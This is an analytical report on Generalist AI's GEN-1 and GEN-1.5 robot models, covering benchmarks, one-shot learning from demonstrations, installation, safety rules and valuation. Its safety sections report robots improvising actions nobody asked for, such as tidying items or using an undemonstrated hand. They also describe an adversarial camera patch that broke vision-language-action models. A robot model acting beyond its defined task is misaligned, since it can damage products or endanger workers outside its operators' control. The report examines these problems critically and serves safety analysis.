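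The independent tests of late 2026 focus on general-purpose language models. Artificial Analysis tested them on physical robot arms in its own laboratory in October, then ran a simulated humanoid test in November. RoboColiseum, a simulation platform, compared four of them on the same tasks. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%. The language models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to Paimon, a dedicated model, at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

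The same article reports that noise or an obstruction in the camera image lowered every language model's score. When researchers removed GPT-6 Astra's record of its earlier actions, it completed two of four block-placing layouts instead of all four. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. A long run of successes under steady lighting would not reveal weaknesses like these.

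Playground measures the share of tasks that the best available model completes at least 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. At GEN-1's folding speed, a model with an 80% success rate would fail 60 times an hour, and the best model still falls short of 80% on most of the tasks.

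None of these tests includes a result for a Generalist model. Rivière and Denain mention the company only as an example of pretraining on real-world data, and the models that Playground names as leaders since August come from other developers. In a simple outside test of GEN-1, someone other than Generalist could choose the task, set the number of attempts in advance and count every failure. Folding 3,000 boxes would take about ten hours at the reported speed. No failures would support a success rate of 99.9%, and around 30 would confirm the 99% that the company already reports.

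## Learning a new task from one demonstration

GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on its best tasks with about an hour of robot recordings for each. Its August 2026 successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no training in between. It is far less reliable this way, averaging 59% across ten simple tasks.

This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from an example in its input while its weights stay fixed. Language models routinely do this. If someone types "Who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*?", adds the answer and then asks about *War and Peace*, the model continues the pattern and names Tolstoy. Generalist AI calls the equivalent input for a robot a physical prompt.

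Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey of the field, distinguish prompting from fine-tuning by where the information about the task ends up. In simplified form:

fine-tuning: next movements = π(h; θ_task)

prompting: next movements = π(h, D; θ)

Here π is the network, h is what the robot has sensed and done so far, θ is the pretrained weights, and θ_task is the weights after fine-tuning. Prompting leaves θ unchanged and adds the demonstration D to the input, so the robot loses the skill if somebody removes D. Harvey (2026) also says in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* that a prompted skill does not persist, although a user can save the recording and load it again.

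### From the pouch to the money

In one of the company's videos, a robot unzips a pencil pouch and takes money out of it. Before this, a person records the unzipping with a pair of handheld grippers, and an engineer uses an on-screen interface to drag the recording into the model's 30-second memory. An 8-second recording would leave 22 seconds for what the robot is sensing now.

The model then predicts the next movement, as it did throughout pretraining. Its memory contains a recording of someone opening a pouch, followed by a live view of a closed pouch, so the likely continuation is to open this one too. The pouch may be in a different place from the one in the recording, so the model can't rely on replaying the recorded path. It has to produce new movements from the live images and correct them as it goes. For the second task, the engineer loads a recording of someone taking money out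 of the pouch.

A single demonstration doesn't specify which of its details the robot should copy, a problem that Li, Han and colleagues (2026) call prompt ambiguity in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*. A video of someone lifting a mug shows the mug, the hand's path and speed, and whether the person held the handle or the body, and the robot has to copy some of these and ignore others. For their own model, Li and colleagues decided that the action, the object, the order of steps and the place to grip should matter, while speed, exact path and lighting should not, and they built training examples to teach that rule. Generalist taught GEN-1.5 no such rule, so a customer who needs the robot to use the handle would have to test whether it copies that part of the demonstration.

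### The ten tasks

IoT Tech News (2026) lists the tasks that Generalist tested: taking money from a purse, twisting the lid off a jar, folding paper, stacking two cups, sweeping up rubbish, opening a book, brushing a cube into a bowl, turning a phone over, unzipping a pouch and removing a vacuum pad. The company also tried very short fine-tuning:

| Data for the task | Change to the weights | Success |
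|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds | None | 59%, average of ten tasks |
| 1 minute | 1 gradient step | 66.5% on one task |
| 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 gradient steps | 83%, average of ten tasks |

The middle row comes from a single task that the company held out of training, so the rise from 59% to 66.5% doesn't measure what one step adds. In some cases, prompting did better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstrations. Generalist did not tune the fine-tuning procedure, so its fine-tuning results may be easy to improve.

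The company takes the small change in the weights (under 0.15% after ten steps) as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. The fast learning is better evidence for this than the small change, because ten steps at roughly pretraining settings can't change the weights much, whether or not the model learns anything.

Generalist gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the 59% average and 9 points for the 83% average. These figures measure how widely results scatter around each average, not the average's margin of error. The company doesn't say which results it compared, but it most likely used the ten tasks' success rates. If so, most of the success rates behind the 59% average fell between about 49% and 69%.

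The company's write-up doesn't give the number of trials either, but the spread offers a clue. Suppose all ten tasks were equally hard, with a true success rate of p, and the robot tried each one n times. Luck alone would scatter the results by about:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.59 and ten trials per task, this comes to 16 points, more than the company reported. About 24 trials per task would bring it down to 10. With so few tasks this is only a rough estimate, but Generalist probably ran a couple of hundred trials in all, which would put the average within six or seven points of the true figure for these ten tasks.

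A more serious omission is a test with no demonstration. A robot that finds a closed pouch in front of it might unzip it anyway, because people usually do that with closed pouches. *Introducing S1*, an announcement by rival Skild AI, quotes Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, on this problem: "Once you have enough data, many behaviors can actually be zero-shot." Zero-shot means that the model needs no example. If GEN-1.5 scored 10% on these tasks without a prompt, the demonstrations accounted for most of its success, whereas a score of 50% would mean they contributed very little.

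Other researchers have run this comparison. On seven new tasks in simulation, the model built by Li and colleagues succeeded 66% of the time with a demonstration video, while a version without the video succeeded 26% of the time. The gap was much smaller on a test built from existing tasks, 72% against 62%. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra on the same 340 task layouts with and without a demonstration, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result. Without a demonstration, the model succeeded in 78 layouts (22.9%).

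Huang and colleagues suggest changing the demonstration while keeping everything else the same. An engineer could put a jar and a pouch on the table and prompt the robot with a demonstration for one or the other. In the company's pouch video, the prompt changes between the two tasks, but so does the scene, because the pouch is already open when the robot reaches for the money.

### Two demonstrations, a simulator and a bare hand

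Generalist's engineers also loaded both pouch recordings at once. The robot unzipped the pouch and went straight on to remove the money, repositioning and regrasping in ways that neither recording showed. The company imagines users assembling long jobs from a library of short prompts. The memory limits this for now, since two 12-second recordings leave only 6 seconds for live observations. At a 59% success rate for each task, the robot would also complete both only about 35% of the time.

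A prompt can also come from a simulator. A script, a trained program or a person controls a simulated robot as it performs the task, and the real robot then does the same task with objects of different sizes in different places. GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated data, so it had never learned to connect a simulator's images with real ones. For the tasks where this works, a factory could prepare a demonstration without stopping its production line.

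A person can sometimes demonstrate the task bare-handed in front of the robot's cameras. This is the most convenient prompt, but it gives the model the least information, because nothing measures how the hand moved. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, tested how much such measurements matter by having GPT-6 Astra unscrew a bottle cap with a robot arm. It failed all three attempts without a demonstration, succeeded in two of three with a video of a robot doing the task, and succeeded in all three with both the video and the recorded movements. Three attempts per condition are too few to be sure of the ranking.

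Generalist AI gives no success rates for chained, simulated or bare-handed prompts.

### The banana and the dustpan

In some of the company's examples, the robot used tools that nobody had demonstrated. Engineers showed GEN-1.5 how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then handed the robot a banana, and it swept with that. When they handed it a dustpan, it changed methods, lifting the block on the pan and tipping it into the bowl.

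The engineers had fine-tuned the model on five minutes of brushing, so these results did not come from a single demonstration. They searched the descriptions of almost 1.9 million pretraining scenes for anything similar and found no dustpan used this way. That makes copying less likely, but a text search can miss a scene if its description leaves out the relevant movement. Generalist doesn't say how many attempts ended with the block in the bowl.

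Another model, fine-tuned with one gradient step to put a block in a bowl, removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl and sometimes put it back. Others used a second hand to free a stuck Lego brick, or started sorting blocks by colour even though the training showed only one block and one bowl. The sorting is an impressive sign of general knowledge, but it would be a fault in a factory that wanted the blocks in one bowl.

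### Why the ability might appear

Learning from one example was an unplanned result of Generalist AI's work to reduce fine-tuning. Its engineers had cut the number of fine-tuning steps from hundreds to tens and then to one before trying none. Pretraining had used random continuous stretches of recorded activity, so it had never included the abrupt jump in a prompt from a person's recording to the robot's live view.

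The company offers two hypotheses. One is that activities in manual work may occur in the same patterns as words in language. A few words are very common while most are rare (a Zipfian distribution), and a rare word tends to turn up several times in one passage and then not for a long while (burstiness). Earlier research links both patterns to in-context learning, plausibly because a model can't memorise every rare item and does better by checking what came just before.

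The other hypothesis is that manual work is repetitive. Someone who has tightened one screw usually tightens another, so a model can predict the second from the first. Language models can already continue patterns this way. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) reports that they could complete complex sequences and kept some of that ability even when researchers replaced the symbols with random ones.

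Generalist could test both ideas by training smaller models on altered data. To test the second, it could cut the recordings so that no training window contained the same action twice. If repetition is the cause, prompting should stop working, while ordinary fine-tuning should degrade much less. To test the Zipfian part of the first, it could make every activity equally common and leave the windows unchanged. The company has not published either experiment.

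Robotics researchers outside the company disagree about how naturally the ability arises. According to Li (2026) in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese news article, Fan thinks the repetition in human recordings may be important, along with the mistakes and recoveries that other developers might edit out. The roboticist Paxton (2026) writes in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that in-context learning doesn't seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. If Generalist's account is right, GEN-1.5 is an exception, and it would be valuable for an outside group to reproduce the result.

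### The claim to be first

Generalist traces the idea of teaching by demonstration to the 1954 patent for Unimate, an early industrial robot that people taught by guiding it through a motion, and to MIT's Copy Demo of 1970. Researchers later trained networks to infer the purpose of a demonstration instead of replaying it. Work on such one-shot imitation dates from at least 2017.

Several projects came close to GEN-1.5 before its release. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024), co-written by Ken Goldberg, describes a model that took recordings of a new task as input and performed the task on a real arm without fine-tuning. Paxton lists others. Instant Policy, which won a workshop prize in 2025, handled many pick-and-place tasks. Edward Johns's team taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day with one demonstration each, partly by splitting tasks into smaller ones. Behavior Prompting Policy used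 single recordings from a UMI gripper as prompts, which is very close to Generalist's method. The start-up Rhoda AI prompted robots with human video earlier in 2026. In July, a month before GEN-1.5, *RoboTTT* (2026) described one-shot imitation from a human video, although its model updates a small set of fast-changing weights as it processes the video.

Radical Ventures, which led the June round, calls GEN-1.5 the first robot model able to learn tasks outside its training data from brief demonstrations. The 2024 work alone contradicts that. Generalist makes a narrower claim, that GEN-1.5 is the first model it knows of to learn a wide range of dexterous tasks this way, and it acknowledges earlier systems that worked with particular objects or kinds of task. The narrower claim is easier to defend, especially since the company did not train the model for this ability, but ten short tasks are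 weak evidence of a wide range.

Skild AI, a competitor that has raised nearly $1.7 billion, released its S1 model for longer tasks later in August. S1 attempts jobs of up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or cooking a pancake, after receiving one video of a person doing the job. Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, contrasted these with "three-second, four-second tasks" in an interview with Wessling for *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (2026). Skild AI trained S1 specifically to follow demonstrations. It scored 66% on unseen tasks, compared with 9% for a version that received written instructions.

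The 66% is not directly comparable with GEN-1.5's 59%. Skild AI scored each step separately, and people stepped in after failures so that every step got a grade. At 66% per step, a ten-step job would succeed less than 2% of the time without retries, though S1 often tries again after a mistake. Skild AI did publish the comparison with written instructions, which makes it easier to see how much the video contributed.

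By November, general-purpose language models could also learn a new task from one demonstration. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports 83.4% success across 50 tasks for a system built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.0% to 85.6%, which implies about 1,000 trials. The system rehearsed each task in a simulator first, whereas GEN-1.5 starts immediately. In October, Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced a model that performs some tasks without a demonstration, on makes of robot it has never controlled.

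### The comparison with GPT-3

The title of the GEN-1.5 announcement echoes that of the GPT-3 paper, and Generalist AI compares the two models' results. By its figures, GPT-3 averaged about 45% across a broad set of language tasks with one example and up to about 65% with around 100. According to Li, Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called one-shot learning a holy grail of robotics and said GEN-1.5 reminded him of first using GPT-3. Fan, whose employer has invested in Generalist, was cautiously optimistic and warned that success depends on how much a new task differs from the training data.

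GEN-1.5 resembles GPT-3 in how people would use it, since both let someone specify a task by giving an example. Their results are less comparable, because GPT-3 took its 100 examples as input and kept its weights fixed, while GEN-1.5 reached 83% by changing its weights. GEN-1.5's memory is too short for 100 demonstrations, and Generalist hasn't published success rates for several demonstrations of the same task in one prompt. SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026), which covered the company's next fundraising about a week after GEN-1.5's release, attributes the 83% to "a few additional examples" without mentioning the extra training.

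### Quick to teach, likely to fail

Generalist concedes that prompted skills are more brittle than fine-tuned ones. With a 59% success rate, the robot fails about two attempts in five. If a second attempt were independent of the first, allowing one retry would raise the success rate to 83%, matching the average after five minutes of data. But a robot that has misunderstood the demonstration will probably repeat its mistake, and it can't retry after tearing the paper it was meant to fold.

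Fine-tuning makes the robot better at the demonstrated method but may leave it less able to cope when that method doesn't fit. Generalist observed that improvisation becomes stronger with fewer gradient steps, presumably because a lightly fine-tuned model keeps more of its general repertoire. The company has not measured how much flexibility the robot loses with each step.

Skild AI's results show a similar pattern. One demonstration in the prompt worked as well as about 380 training examples, but its conventional model overtook the prompted one with more data and reached 86% with 2,000 examples. For a customer with a repetitive job, an hour or even a week of extra preparation is worthwhile if the robot runs for a year. Prompting suits jobs that change several times a day, provided someone is nearby to deal with failures. It could also let an engineer find out in a few minutes whether a task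 is worth fine-tuning for. The company describes prompting as a fast way to reach a base level that further training can improve.

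## Customers, installation and safety

Faster teaching shortens only one part of putting a robot to work. Li points out that a customer can often buy the robot off the shelf, and that the expensive part is making it do a new job reliably at a new site. Each new use has required another round of recording, training, testing and corrections by engineers. Generalist's business depends on making that whole process cheaper.

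### One installation, step by step

Generalist's job advertisements and a profile by the investment research firm Sacra describe most of the steps in an installation, though the company has not published an account of a complete one. A factory that wants a robot to fold its boxes can serve as an example.

The two companies first choose a workflow and agree what counts as success. Generalist's *Field Applications Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement for staff who run installations, refers to measuring success rates "against partner success criteria". These may be stricter than the criteria for a demonstration, since a factory might reject a box for a crushed corner that would not matter in a video. This step takes only staff time, but a bad choice wastes everything spent afterwards.

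Generalist then recreates the job on its own premises, using the customer's parts and measures of success, according to Sacra's *Generalist*. For a job involving boxes, it uses a pallet of the factory's cardboard and a copy of its workbench. The field engineer buys the materials and builds any simple fixtures. A job that depends on a moving conveyor or an expensive product costs more to recreate.

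The engineer also coordinates the recording of robot data, which took about an hour for each of the main GEN-1 results. That hour doesn't include mounting the cameras, wiring the equipment or calibrating the arm. Next, the engineer starts training Generalist's model, runs the resulting versions on a robot and compares them. The company's researchers work on problems that more recordings don't fix.

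Testing then moves to the customer's site and often to the customer's own robot. The factory may have different lighting from Generalist's office, or a second cardboard supplier. Suppose it uses five box sizes from two suppliers on two shifts, which makes 20 combinations, and wants 300 folds of each. At GEN-1's speed, the folding alone would take:

20 × 300 × 12.1 seconds ≈ 20 hours

In this example, testing the robot takes 20 times as long as recording its training data, and someone has to supply the cardboard and check the boxes.

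Failures continue after the launch. If a robot causes a jam, a worker on the line clears it, and an engineer finds out whether the cause was a loose camera, a worn gripper or a gap in the training data. This can be a separate job. An advertisement for a "Forward Deployed Robotics Engineer" published by the venture capital firm Index Ventures (2026) describes an engineer who works through reports from warehouse robots, reproduces each fault, collects diagnostic data and deals first with problems that could affect the whole fleet. If the remedy is more training, the customer should repeat at least some of the tests, because new weights can change behaviour that used to work.

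Most of the cost is therefore probably skilled labour. Generalist has not published its installation costs, but as an illustration, two engineers working on the box-folding job for four weeks at $100 an hour each would cost $32,000. A customer with ten identical workstations could pay $3,200 for each, plus some checks, while a customer with only one would pay the full $32,000 for it.

The company is trying to hand some of this work to customers. Generalist's advertisement for a product engineer describes software that customers and installation partners will use to teach, check, diagnose and run the robots. The advertisement lists the current product as web interfaces, programming interfaces, hardware, robot interfaces and "human processes". The last item suggests that people still do part of what the customer is buying.

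### Who is buying

In April 2026, Generalist AI made GEN-1 available to what it calls early access partners. USV (Union Square Ventures), one of the new investors, wrote in June that the company was working closely with "select early adopters". By late August, Generalist had a few customers and was adjusting the model to their needs, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI机器人黑马Generalist估值飙至30亿 通用模型或引爆行业ChatGP* (中财网, 2026). People who want to use GEN-1.5 can join a waitlist on Generalist's homepage.

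Generalist has not disclosed its revenue, its prices, its customers' names or the number of robots doing paid work with its models. It is also unclear how many of its "partners" pay. Sacra expects the company to charge for pilot projects and then for deployment contracts, but this is an analyst's guess. Sacra also describes the early contracts as closer to engineering projects than to software subscriptions, which fits the job advertisements.

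Generalist AI hopes that customers will provide data as well as money. In April it advertised a job, *Applied AI & Partnerships*, for someone to make sure that lessons from partners reach the people improving the model. Its June funding announcement described a "flywheel" in which better models do more useful work, and data from that work improves the next models. This could give Generalist recordings of real failures, which people wearing grippers can't supply. But some customers may refuse to share recordings of their production lines, especially if the resulting model will also serve their competitors. The announcement gives no figure for the data collected this way.

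In July, one supplier, the Chinese arm maker Elite Robots (2026), publicly confirmed that Generalist had used its arms to collect data and test GEN-1. The announcement gives no order size or price, and its performance figures for GEN-1 come from Generalist's own post. Elite Robots says its arms run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures. A robot that fails at three boxes an hour would spoil about 300,000 boxes in that time, so the model's mistakes are a much greater risk to customers than a broken arm.

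A week after that announcement, the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to a list of products it considers a security risk. *The Next Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the robotics trade association A3, describes the measure as an import ban with exemptions for approved devices. It mentions humanoids, four-legged robots and robot vacuums but doesn't say whether the measure covers factory arms. If it does, Generalist may need other suppliers for its American customers, and its claim that one model can control many makes of arm would become commercially important.

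Competitors have disclosed more about where their robots work and for whom. The logistics company GXO pays Agility Robotics to use its humanoid robot, Digit, under a multi-year contract signed in 2024. Agility reported in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, a modest average of roughly 200 a day.

Skild AI has arranged to supply its model through the robot makers ABB, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots. It also plans to work with the manufacturer Foxconn, using the model to assemble Nvidia computers. This is an announced plan rather than evidence of paid work, but it could put Skild's model on robots that factories already own, while Generalist sets up its customers one at a time. Sacra also points to Dexterity, a robotics company that sells production guarantees and safety monitoring along with its robots. A factory manager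 may prefer those guarantees to a more capable model without them.

### Useful and unwanted improvisation

In the GEN-1 post, Generalist AI raises a safety problem with its own product. It says the robots did things they were not specifically trained to do, such as shaking a bag to settle an object inside, tidying misplaced items and reaching for falling objects. The company considers this behaviour a strength because it helps robots recover from accidents, but warns that these are "physical actions with real consequences".

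Whether these actions help depends on the workplace. Shaking a bag is harmless if it holds screws, but may break glass vials. If an inspector has set a faulty part aside, a robot that tidies it back into the tray could cause it to be sent to a customer. A robot that grabs a falling phone may save it, but could collide with a worker who is also reaching for it.

The company concludes that users have to define success for each workflow, including what the robot should not do. It says it aims to improve its methods for making the model do what its users want, which it calls "alignment". The post doesn't describe these methods or report how often the robots did something unwanted.

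Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 improvises more often and in more sophisticated ways than GEN-1, which makes the problem more pressing. Lightly fine-tuned models improvise most, so the quickest way to teach a robot may also make its behaviour the hardest to predict. In one test, the model used either hand to brush a block, although every demonstration used the same hand. A safety engineer who had watched only the demonstrations might have assumed that the other arm would stay still.

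### Safeguards outside the model

The usual solution is to keep the robot's movements within limits that the model can't change. The arm's controller can cap speed and force regardless of the network's output. International guidance on robots that share a workspace with people allows a force of up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, on a hand trapped against something. The limit is 280 newtons for a brief knock where the hand can move away.

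A force limit that is safe with one tool can be dangerous with another. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a 10-square-centimetre rubber pad, but 1,400 when applied through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres. A customer who uses Generalist's many end effectors therefore has to reassess the risk with each one.

Speed limits also conflict with productivity. The energy of a moving arm is:

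energy = ½ × mass × speed²

GEN-1 folded boxes 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. If all of that gain came from faster arm movements, the arm would carry almost eight times the energy in a collision (2.8² = 7.8). Some of the gain probably came from less hesitation, which adds no danger.

A safety controller, a separate and much simpler computer, enforces these limits by monitoring the arm and stopping it when it breaks one. Robot makers commonly build such functions to "performance level d", which permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate that rate for a neural network with 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take 1,000 robots running day and night for about four months, and the result might no longer hold after a change to the weights. Engineers can instead analyse a simple controller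 part by part and duplicate its circuits so that one fault doesn't disable it.

Many factories also keep people away from the moving arm. A fence with a gate that cuts the power is the simplest method. A laser scanner can replace the fence if it detects a person early enough. Safety engineers typically assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to detect someone and stop, and its arm moves at 1 metre per second, the scanner needs to react at a distance of at least:

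(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres

Engineers then add a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms. This protection takes up floor space, and the robot has to stop whenever a worker comes in to clear a jam.

These measures protect people much better than products. A robot can crack a phone screen or return a faulty part to the tray without exceeding any limit on force, speed or position. The factory also needs a model that has learned what to leave alone, and checks such as a camera or scale at the end of the line.

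### Training on what not to do

Borong Zhang and colleagues at Peking University tested one way to teach such restraint in *SafeVLA* (2025). They gave the model a reward for completing a task and a separate cost for unsafe actions, such as disturbing fragile objects or dangerous equipment. Training then looked for the highest reward that kept the average cost below a limit:

maximise R − λ × (C − d)

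R is the average reward, C the average cost and d the permitted cost. The weight λ rises while C exceeds d, so unsafe actions are penalized more heavily until the model stops taking them. In simulated household tasks, this reduced the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised the success rate by 3.85% compared with the best earlier method.

This is encouraging because the robot became safer without becoming less useful. But about a sixth of the cost remained, and a limit on the average still permits an occasional serious accident. The method also works only for dangers that someone has included in the cost. For example, the cost would have to account for an inspector's habit of putting faulty parts to one side.

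In another experiment, described in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), Taowen Wang and colleagues placed a small coloured patch, designed to confuse the network, in the camera's view. The patch lowered success rates in simulated tasks by up to 100%. This result shows why a safety function should not depend on the same camera and network that control the task. However, an ordinary sticker is very unlikely to have the same effect, and a failed task is not necessarily dangerous.

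Neither experiment included a Generalist model. The company's posts on GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 include no safety test that measured how often the models took harmful or unwanted actions.

### What the rules require

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The new edition includes the earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. It focuses on hazards and protective functions, whether a program or a neural network determines the robot's movements. A factory can therefore use a learned model if the safeguards around it are good enough.

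This makes the company that assembles the installation especially important. Elite Robots can document the safety of its arm, but not the safety of that arm combined with Generalist's gripper, a customer's knife and a model that may use either hand. Generalist doesn't say in its public material who takes responsibility for the combination. Sacra lists safety certification among the reasons pilot projects could be slow to become regular business.

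The United States has no federal workplace safety rule specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies on general duties and rules for machinery, and companies use the U.S. version of ISO 10218 to show that they have taken reasonable precautions.

The European Union deals with machine learning more directly. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in behaviour.

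The strictest procedure, assessment by an independent body, applies when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm. Generalist can probably avoid this requirement by leaving safety functions to a conventional controller.

The requirement to stay within a defined task is harder to reconcile with what the company sells. A box-folding robot has a clear task, but GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after a 12-second demonstration. The demonstration doesn't change the model's weights, so lawyers could argue about whether its behaviour has "evolved".

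The regulation also covers physical or digital changes made after a machine is on the market. If a customer makes a change that the manufacturer didn't plan for, and it creates a new hazard that requires extra guards, the customer can become responsible for the manufacturer's legal duties. Teaching the robot to fold a different box would probably not count as such a change, but giving it a knife and showing it how to open a box might.

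## What a $2 billion price assumes

Generalist has disclosed no revenue, so outsiders can't compare the June price with its sales. They can still work out what the investors bought and how much the company would have to grow to repay them.

### The arithmetic of the June round

The investors paid $400 million for shares in a company priced at $1.6 billion before their money and $2 billion after it:

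share bought = $0.4 billion ÷ $2.0 billion = 20%

That 20% is shared by everyone who invested in the round. Generalist AI says its major existing investors all "participated significantly", so the new investors hold less than 20% between them. The $1.6 billion figure is right only if the company issued new shares for all the money. Start-ups sometimes let founders or early staff sell some of their own shares in a round. If such sales had made up $50 million of the total, the company would have received $350 million and its value before the investment would have been $1.65 billion.

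The $2 billion valuation is calculated as if every share were worth the same, which is probably wrong. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which let them take their money back before other shareholders are paid if the company is sold at a low price. Suppose a buyer paid $1 billion for Generalist. A 20% stake would bring in $200 million, but on ordinary preferred terms the June investors could take back their $400 million instead. The company has not published its terms. If they are like this, the June investors took less risk, and the founders' shares are worth less, than the $2 billion price suggests.

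The cost of replacing the company's recordings can explain very little of the $1.6 billion. If a rival paid $50 for each recorded hour, to cover wages, devices and checking, half a million hours would cost $25 million, or $100 million at $200 an hour. Time is a bigger obstacle, since a rival recording 10,000 hours a week would need almost a year to catch up. But Dyna Robotics already reports more than a million hours of human video. The June investors were therefore paying mostly for the team, its training methods and the chance of a very large business later.

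### Before and after June

The price had risen quickly from 2025, when Generalist raised $140 million at a $440 million valuation, according to Forbes' *Generalist Is Betting Its Robot-Training Gloves Will Usher In Robotics’ ChatGPT Moment* (2026). Sacra puts the total raised before June at about $140 million, so Forbes may have combined several rounds, or the earlier rounds may have been small.

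The June valuation is about 4.5 times the 2025 valuation of $440 million, but part of the increase is the new cash. If the $440 million included the money raised in 2025, a 10% stake was worth $44 million then. The shares issued in June cut that stake to 8%, worth $160 million, which is 3.6 times as much. If the $440 million excluded the money raised in 2025, the stake rose to about 2.8 times its earlier value.

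Less than twelve weeks after the June announcement, the company raised more money. It filed a Form D, the notice US companies file when they sell securities privately, for an offering of about $208 million. Investors had already bought about $198 million of it, 凤凰网 reports. This is the best-documented part of the August deal because the company makes the filing itself, but a Form D does not give a valuation.

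The rest comes from unnamed sources. According to SiliconANGLE, Axios reported that 8VC led the investment and that several existing investors joined. 凤凰网 adds that the valuation was higher than in June but gives no exact figure. 中财网 puts the valuation at $3 billion and describes the deal as an extension of the Series B, which brings that round to about $600 million. With the earlier $140 million, Generalist has raised a total of roughly $740 million.

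If the $3 billion includes the new money, the August investors bought about 6.6% of the company, and the share price rose 40% after June ($2.8 billion ÷ $2 billion). The June investors' stake shrank from 20% to 18.7%, but its value on paper rose to $560 million.

GEN-1.5 came out about a week before the reports and may explain some of the increase. However, 8VC already owned shares from June. A higher price from an existing investor is weaker evidence than one from a newcomer, because it also raises the reported value of the shares the investor already holds. 8VC did put in new money at that price, so it stood to lose money if the price was too high.

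### What investors pay for rivals

Several competitors have much higher valuations:

| Company | What it is building | Valuation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Humanoid robots and their models | $39 billion | September 2025 |
| Skild AI | Robot models | about $14 billion | reported August 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | Robot models | about $11 billion | May 2026 |
| Apptronik | Humanoid robots | over $5.5 billion | February 2026 |
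| Genesis AI | A model and a wheeled robot | $3.5 billion | November 2026 |
| Generalist | Robot models | $3 billion, from unnamed sources | August 2026 |

Figure (2025) announced its own valuation, Dina reports Genesis's, and 中财网 reports Skild's. Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026) covers Apptronik's round of about $520 million, whose investors include Google and Mercedes-Benz.

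Physical Intelligence is the closest comparison because it also makes models for other companies' robots. In November 2024 it raised about $403 million at a $2 billion valuation, according to the data site DefiLlama. Generalist made almost exactly the same deal 19 months later. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reports that Physical Intelligence then raised $600 million at that valuation. It raised another $1.05 billion at about $11 billion in May 2026.

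If each valuation included the new money, an investor from 2024 had made this gain on paper by May:

($5.6 billion − $0.6 billion) ÷ $2 billion = 2.5

($11 billion − $1.05 billion) ÷ $5.6 billion ≈ 1.8

2.5 × 1.8 ≈ 4.4 times the original investment

In October, Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise another $1 billion or more at a valuation of about $20 billion. The deal was not final on 27 October, according to Sacra's page on the company. A day later, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that other investors had pushed up the price before customers had paid the company anything.

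This history makes Generalist's June price look modest, at less than a fifth of the valuation investors had given Physical Intelligence two weeks earlier. But the comparison only shows that Generalist was cheaper. Both prices are too high if investors are too optimistic about robot models in general.

Not every robotics company's valuation is still rising. In October, Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion in Figure at a valuation of $38 billion before the new money, according to *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (Blake, 2026). That is slightly below the $39 billion valuation at which Figure's previous round ended a year earlier, so its shares would not have gained value in that time. SoftBank discussed buying a majority stake in the humanoid maker 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake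 in Humanoid Maker 1X*.

Generalist was also raising money at a time when investors were unusually generous. The news site Claw Times cites an analysis by FoundEvo of 27 start-ups in "physical AI", a category that covers robots, autonomous vehicles and some chips. They raised more than $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $4 billion of it in robotics. The count is incomplete, but Generalist's June round equals about a tenth of that quarter's robotics total.

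### The investors' case

Toews, whose firm led the June round, thinks robotics could become the largest market of this generation. Language models are changing office work, but he writes that such work makes up "less than half of the global economy" and that most human labour is still physical.

Generalist AI makes a similar argument about the number of robots, saying millions are already working and "billions more are coming" to factories, farms, restaurants, homes and other places. The robots will have different bodies, but each will need a model to control it. The investors hope one company can supply that model for many makes of robot, much as Microsoft supplied Windows to many PC makers.

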